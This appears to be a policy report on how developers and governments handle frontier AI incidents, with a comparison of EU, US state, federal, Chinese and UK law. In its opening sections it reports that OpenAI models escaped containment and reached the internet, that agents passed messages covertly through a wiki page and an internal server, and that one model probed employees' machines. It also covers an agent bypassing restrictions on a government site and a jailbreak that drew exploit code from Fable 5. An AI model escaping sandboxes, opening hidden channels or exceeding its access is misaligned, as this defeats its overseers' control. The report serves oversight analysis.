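IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case for the model's internet access assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, and monitoring detected it. Neither assumption concerned whether OpenAI could then stop the run, which shows that even a well-argued safety case can omit a step that later fails.

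After stopping the run, OpenAI paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. This second pause was broader than the August one and lasted until 1 October. OpenAI would resume only after it had confirmed the fix and done more adversarial testing. It decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, and planned a new run with better alignment training.

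On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety frameworks had mostly required such documentation before release, but both of OpenAI's escapes involved models that no customer was using.

### The controls OpenAI had by November

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training with stronger containment. Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that frontier models no longer get internet access during training. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated.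 It is much better to find these gaps in a planned test, but the results are also a reason to expect more gaps.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, covers three stages of a model's life: research, use by OpenAI's staff and release to customers. The company now prepares safety cases and requires a review before a model moves to the next stage. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all internal use with tools and most other use inside and outside the company.

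If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the system stops the work automatically. A research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). If the alert had triggered such a stop in September, the run would have ended about 16 minutes after the escape instead of about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

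But the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automatic system orders a halt. On 27 June, the staff on call decided not to order one. An independent evaluator could stage an escape without warning, then time how long OpenAI takes to order a halt and how long the halt takes to work.

### The case for leaving the decision to developers

The main advantage of leaving these decisions to developers is speed. On 20 July OpenAI could cut off its research models within hours of finding the evidence, while a regulator would first have had to learn that the models existed. OpenAI also knew which jobs were dangerous, so it could restart the safe ones without waiting for the rest. A regulator with less information would probably have had to stop all the jobs or none of them.

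Developers sometimes act against their short-term interests, too. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra before establishing that the model met the Critical threshold. It also published a detailed account of the Hugging Face incident, including its own staff's mistakes.

### The case against it

Developers decide for themselves what counts as serious. When OpenAI tested new safeguards by replaying its long-task model's misbehaviour, it judged every action they missed to be low-severity. OpenAI reports that in one case the model explored other machines belonging to the employee it was working for and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into other employees' machines, "without a good reason to do so". That may well have been harmless, but an outside reviewer could reasonably have rated it more severe.

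Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with pausing internal use of that model and explaining the problem in detail. But he argues that people have come to expect misbehaviour from models and respond to it only as far as it interferes with a planned release. On that view, better monitoring can make it easier to keep using a model whose underlying behaviour nobody has fixed.

Two companies can also respond differently to similar risks. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had decided against a pause days before OpenAI announced its own in August. Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report and argued that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. Both companies may have been right, since they had different models and safeguards. But each was judging its own work while preparing to go public, and investors had a lot to lose from a long delay.

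Outsiders often learn of incidents late. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a related case in which a model took over a wiki page so that agents could exchange messages. OpenAI did not disclose this for weeks while it dealt with the Hugging Face incident, and is now preparing a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics in June, but the authorities did not hear about it until September. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed individual patients' records.

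A company may also interpret its promises in its own favor. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Outsiders have little chance of settling such a dispute if only the developer can see the evidence.

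Some employees with access to that evidence have left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, judged current models low-risk but personally put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%.

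On 27 June, staff saw a warning and carried on. Resignations are weak evidence of how often this happens, because people leave for many reasons and cannot always disclose what they saw.

In a statement on AI policy, OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national safety rules based on models' capabilities, and plans to work with other developers on voluntary standards in the meantime. OpenAI has an interest in shaping any such rules, but also a good reason to want its rivals to follow them.

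### Pausing together

The cost of a pause depends partly on whether rivals pause too. Suppose a two-week pause costs a company $67 million in idle chips and $100 million in lost business, but saves it $80 million in expected lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The company loses $87 million if it pauses alone, but gains $13 million if its rivals pause too and it loses no business to them. Neither figure includes the benefit to people outside the company, who might gain far more from the pause than the company loses.

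In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that a developer should pause certain work when its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would hear about the result and pause related work too. Everyone would resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett considered four versions of this scheme. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, hire a single auditor to test all their models, or follow a legal requirement. A voluntary scheme is the easiest to start but also the easiest for a company to back out of. An agreement is firmer, but they warned that it might violate antitrust law.

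US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to limit output. A promise by rival companies to delay better models could look like such an agreement, because the company in the example keeps its $100 million in business only if customers cannot get a better model elsewhere.

A safety motive may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI developers could distinguish their case by showing that a pause was short, narrow and tied to a specific test result. An agreement on a general slowdown would be harder to defend.

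In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Public statements supporting the same policy are weaker evidence of an agreement than a contract or a private deal would be, but the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even useful talks about safety.

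According to the Associated Press, Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. Developers can already take many steps on their own, such as pausing training or publishing the results that led them to pause. They need legal protection mainly for promises to stop together. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Such guidance could, for example, let developers warn one another about a dangerous test result but forbid them to agree on release dates.

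## What the law already requires developers to report and lets governments order

The European Union and three US states have laws written for frontier models. All four laws require developers to disclose how they manage serious risks and to report certain incidents, but only the EU's explicitly lets officials take a model off the market. The US federal government and the UK rely on voluntary testing, and China regulates AI mainly through registration and rules on content.

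### The European Union's powers

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Its strictest duties concern models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. Developers must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, when they know they are building such a model. They must also assess and reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

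These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them took effect on 2 August 2026, as scheduled. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), amendments to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

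The Commission exercises those powers through its AI Office. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as three steps of increasing force. First, the office can demand documents and information, including test results and summaries of training data. If these are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists issues a formal alert about a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. The developer must then give the evaluators access, including to the source code if necessary. Finally, the office can require the developer to act.

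Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* lets the European Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses. It can require measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". The clause on restriction and withdrawal does not mention an evaluation, and requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate. This difference could matter in an emergency, though a developer could still argue in court that ordering a withdrawal without first evaluating the model was neither necessary nor appropriate.

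The Commission may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before it requests a measure. If the developer offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Act also gives developers the same right to be heard that manufacturers have under EU product-safety law. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can skip this step when the matter is too urgent.

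The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion.

The Act is weaker before a model reaches the market, which is when OpenAI's two most serious incidents of 2026 happened. Restriction, withdrawal and recall all concern a model's place on the market, and the Act excludes research and testing before that point. But the Act also requires developers to notify the Commission of models still in training, and its accompanying Code of Practice covers a model's whole life. The Commission might therefore be able to require stronger safeguards during training, but the Act gives it no express power to stop a training run.

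The European Commission does not seem eager to use its strongest powers. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases that dialogue cannot settle. This makes some sense, since developers explain more to officials who are not building a case against them. It also suits an office that is short of staff. Christoph reports that the unit for systemic-risk models is small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

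Christoph uses the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, as a guide to how the Commission might enforce the AI Act. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, and later against TikTok and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission can also use that law against AI products. In January 2026, seven months before its AI Act powers began, it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok.

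### How quickly developers must report to the EU

The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which run from when a developer learns that its model was involved.

| What the model caused, or probably caused | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
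| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the escape or theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Developers have twice as long to send the first report for a death as for a security breach, probably because a breach may still be spreading when the developer finds it, while working out whether a model contributed to a death can take time.

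The deadline for a report depends on when the developer becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI traced the break-in at Hugging Face to its own models only on 20 July, so if the Code covered those models, the first report was due on 25 July, twelve days after the attack ended. The scanning that OpenAI's staff investigated on 27 June, when a halt might have prevented the attack, would not have been a serious incident, because nothing serious had happened yet.

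Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code. Meta has not, so it must show another way that it complies with the Act. The Commission has warned companies that did not sign to expect more requests for information.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, though most of its requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and explain how much outside evaluators were involved.

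Developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of confidential report. The first is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's *internal* use of its models, due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The second covers each "critical safety incident" and is due within 15 days of discovery. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

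SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. There are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

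Only the last kind of incident, deception by the model, can occur without anybody being harmed, and it does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it. California therefore receives reports of very few near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack qualifies. Nobody died, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion, but a lawyer for the state could argue that agents passing notes through an internal server were deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls. OpenAI's lawyer could reply that the agents were hiding nothing and only using a channel nobody had closed. The September escape is even less likely to qualify, since the model found a gap in a filter and OpenAI's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A regulator would still want to know about both incidents.

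The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition of an incident, which also includes theft of model weights that results in property damage. But they cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a warning would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report, makes misleading statements about its compliance or breaks its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A two-week pause would cost a developer the $67 million in idle chips estimated earlier, so one that had promised to pause would save far more by breaking the promise than it would pay for that violation. Lawsuits and damage to its reputation might change that calculation.

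Making a framework enforceable also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company doesn't violate its framework by failing to pause if the framework includes no promise to pause. A company that has made that promise can also remove it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

SB 53 gives no official the power to halt a model. In 2024, the California legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled and forbidden them to release one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, state legislators then turned from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

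### New York and Illinois

New York also scaled back its bill. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after reaching an agreement to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the amendments, which follow California's approach, on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027.

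New York's version is stricter than California's in a few places. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours can start as soon as the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. Developers need the state's agreement to report on internal risks less often than every three months. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the insurance publisher IRMI.

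New York also created an office to run the system, inside the department that supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must file a statement about their ownership every two years and help pay for the office. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the department may consider requiring further reports or publications. New York could then learn more without passing a new law, which matters because a list of useful indicators can be out of date within a year.

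Illinois enacted the third of these laws in July 2026. It copies most of the other two and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, which neither of them requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027, but developers do not have to publish frameworks or undergo audits until January 2028.

The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, and must have no financial interest in the company. The auditor mainly checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which mostly requires the developer to follow its own framework. A company that carefully follows a weak framework should therefore pass, and could do better than a company with safer models that sometimes breaks a strict one. The report must also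 assess the developer's internal controls in detail, which is more useful because failures like the one on 27 June come from unclear authority as often as from bad tests.

Finding auditors may be hard. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or the independence the law requires.

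The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed the state senate, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state cannot refuse to accept it because the model is dangerous. A developer that files nothing faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of 1% of revenue for the smallest company the rule covers.

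The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state makes companies disclose their risks and leaves the public to judge them. The comparison fits all three states' laws, but disclosure is less useful for AI risks. An investor who reads about a risk can sell the shares, whereas a hospital can do little about a risk from somebody else's AI model.

The three laws may not last in their present form. Each lets developers meet some requirements by following an equivalent federal standard, if the state recognises one, and Congress could override the laws entirely. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI, although support is growing for the states' approach of requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

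### California's new verifiers and auditors

In 2026 California also passed two laws on who may check AI companies' work. SB 813 sets up a system of "independent verification organisations", and the state will set requirements for their expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess. The system is voluntary and the law takes effect on 1 January, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reported.

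Neither law requires developers to submit models for testing or lets verifiers block a model. The laws could become important later, because a legislature that wants to require outside tests needs qualified people to run them. The state has until 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audits begin, to certify the first verification organisations.

Independent verification will be expensive. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by McNerney's office. OpenAI provided the access for free, and the model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no evidence that this distorted METR's findings. But a verifier that depends on the company under investigation for its main tool is less independent than the state's requirements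 will presumably demand, and few non-profits could pay for that much access themselves.

### The US order of 2 June and the unpublished framework

No US federal law requires developers to test frontier models or report incidents with them. The main federal policy is an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for early access.

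The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models", after consulting other officials. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, can then use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers get access to the model.

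The 30 days were a compromise. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14.

The order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can therefore refuse to take part, or take part and still release the model after the government has found something alarming. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, point out that refusing could still hurt a company's chances of winning government contracts or becoming a trusted partner. The largest developers all want government business, so that risk may be enough to make them take part most of the time.

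The order's refusal of licensing limits only what officials may build on that section. Another section preserves all the powers agencies already have. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls, which are unrelated to the benchmark, to take two Anthropic models offline.

The order also covers only cyber abilities. A model that gave outstanding help with biological weapons but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, though CAISI might test it for biological dangers under a separate voluntary agreement.

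On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The benchmark and thresholds are classified. The White House did not publish the framework, although it is unclassified, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

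The government has good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since attackers could learn from it which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and developers could train their models to score below the threshold. It has much less reason to withhold the framework from the public, whom the framework is meant to protect. Three of the companies it is meant to check have already seen a draft. The framework presumably explains what happens during the 30 days and what the government does with a bad result, and knowing this wouldn't help an attacker.

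### China and the United Kingdom

China's government has more power to stop an AI service than any US state has, although it designed its rules chiefly to control content. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. Regulators had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024.

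Under the same measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop producing it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. During an inspection, it must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled the data and how its algorithms work. Regulators can order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. They can also have a foreign service blocked in China if it breaks the rules.

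A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 sets numerical thresholds for some safeguards. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it ought to answer. No Western law has control indicators with fixed thresholds like these. But most of the risks in the standard concern political content, discrimination, commercial violations and privacy, and a fixed bank of test questions reveals little about what a determined attacker could get from the model.

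Chinese law also requires faster reporting of security incidents. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours. Under this rule, an AI developer would have to report a break-in at its data centre, but not a worrying test result. The 2023 measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they would not have applied to a research model like the one that escaped in September.

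The UK has a lot of expertise but little authority. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, but only when developers agree. Levi and colleagues consider this a more institutionalised role than the US government has, and the institute's published work on monitoring and on Mythos 5 supports their view. The UK government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models. Without such a law, the institute cannot demand access to a model, set a deadline for reports or delay a release. It can warn the developer, tell ministers and publish its findings.

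### Stopping a model under older laws

Governments and courts can sometimes use laws unrelated to catastrophic risk to stop an AI product. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about four weeks, until it had made changes that satisfied the authority. The order worked quickly, but it was based on privacy violations. The authority would have had no grounds to act against a model that complied with privacy law, even if the model helped terrorists.

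On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which California's officials cannot do. According to Claims Journal, the suit relies on the state's laws against unfair business practices and quotes company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

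California's unfair competition law allows courts to order a company to stop an unlawful or unfair practice, but the plaintiffs face several obstacles. A private plaintiff must normally have lost money or property because of the practice, and a risk of future catastrophe is not yet such a loss. The companies can also argue that the legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure. The plaintiffs have a decent reply, because SB 53 states that its duties add to those in other laws.

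The companies' warnings that AI might be dangerous are awkward for them, but such general statements are weak evidence that a particular training run is unfair to anyone. A judge, who lacks a regulator's staff and technical knowledge, would also have to specify which models the order covers and when the companies may resume.

The attorney general could bring a similar case without showing any lost money. If a developer had broken SB 53, the attorney general could ask a court to order it to stop the violation. If the violation were a missing report, the court would more likely order the company to file it than to switch off the model, since filing would end the violation.

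### What officials know, and when

The table compares the powers that governments have specifically over AI, leaving out the older laws.

| | Fastest deadline for reporting an incident | Can officials stop a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 days, under the Code | Yes, once it is on the market | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, otherwise 15 days | No | $1 million per violation |
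| New York (from 2027) | 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, otherwise 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois (from 2027) | 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk, otherwise 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| US order of 2 June | None | No | None |
| China | 4 hours, for significant cybersecurity incidents | Yes, a service offered to the public | Depends on the law broken |
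| UK | None | No | None |

None of these regimes requires a developer to send the government its live risk indicators. Officials learn about a model when the developer releases it, when a periodic report is due, or after something has gone wrong.

If a developer went from confirming four severe bypasses of its safeguards a week to confirming 20, and the rate stayed there, SB 53 would not require it to tell California. The quarterly summaries cover only risks from the company's internal use of its models, and these bypasses involve customers. They would become reportable as a critical safety incident only if one of them led to a catastrophe. If that took six months, the developer would by then have confirmed about 520 bypasses instead of the usual 104.

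The EU would probably find out sooner. Developers that sign the Code must send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to believe the explanation no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models. A fivefold rise in severe bypasses ought to require an update. But the developer decides whether it does, and one that wants to avoid attention could describe the rise as a temporary problem that its next classifier will fix.

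The AI Office could use its existing powers to depend less on the developer's judgment. It can request information, so it could ask each developer for the weekly number of confirmed bypasses and the number of conversations staff had read to find them. If it found a problem with a model, it could accept a binding commitment from the developer to keep supplying those figures. The Act does not describe a continuous feed of data, and a developer might challenge an open-ended request. A series of separate requests would be easier to defend but would create more work for an office that is already short of staff.

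New York may have the clearest route to regular reporting by AI developers, because its financial regulator can write new reporting rules for them and already collects regular data from the banks and insurers it supervises. The regulator would still have to write the rule and hire people who understand the data. Even then, if the reported numbers rose suddenly, it could only ask the company to explain why.

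## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

No US law on AI gives officials the power to take a frontier model off the market, but in June 2026 they used an export control law to take two Anthropic models offline. They issued the order three days after the models' release, in response to a report of one jailbreak, and lifted it 18 days later.

### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that helps defenders find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, AISI and private testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands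 of hours before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the government. In March the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over an earlier version of Mythos. Officials had approved access for 111 organisations, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. According to the Washington Post, one of those added was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The Post also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order.

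Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak within days of the launch and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to sources familiar with Amazon, Jassy told Bessent that the cyber abilities of every developer's frontier models, not only Anthropic's, were a concern.

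The government and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Most of these accounts come from unnamed sources with an interest in the dispute.

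At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could access either model, whether abroad, in the United States or on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

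The letter cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other allows licence requirements where the risk of "military-intelligence" use is unacceptable. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the second power concerns a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the order covered citizens of every foreign country. Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models* reports that the letter did not mention cybersecurity.

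Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving someone a model's weights would probably count as a release. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a request and receives an answer without seeing the weights. The Commerce Department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release.

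The department could reply that a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy of it, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the program as an export of its source code.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority at least plausible on its face. Export-control rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That argument supports controls on dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards cannot keep those answers from users, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also notes that export controls had not traditionally covered remote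 access, so the House passed a bill in January to extend them to it.

### What the jailbreak showed

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Sacks described this as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic then tested less capable models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could reproduce the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from less capable models. A jailbreak with no further benefit to attackers would be at level 0 on the draft severity scale Anthropic published soon afterwards.

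Some outside experts agreed. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security, assessed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and considered the government's response far out of proportion to it. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Stamos also organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

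Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the same jailbreak would also let Fable 5 find hard flaws. Weaker models could find these flaws because they were easy to find. Testers would have to try the jailbreak on flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but the detailed results in its public statement cover only the flaws in Amazon's report.

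Officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, calls such a standard unattainable in practice, and no other developer could have met it either.

Anthropic instead trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, so Anthropic also has to detect and stop repeated attempts.

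The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had identified the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. For the work in Amazon's report, the fix therefore mostly changes which model answers. The fix is more useful if the jailbreak could also have unlocked abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks.

Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the department had treated as inadequate. The two views can be consistent, since strong safeguards can still have a serious gap. But Anthropic, which made CAISI's view public, had a strong incentive to choose the most flattering words.

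### How the government restored access

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, later met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei stayed in the background. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that people familiar with the talks said this reduced friction.

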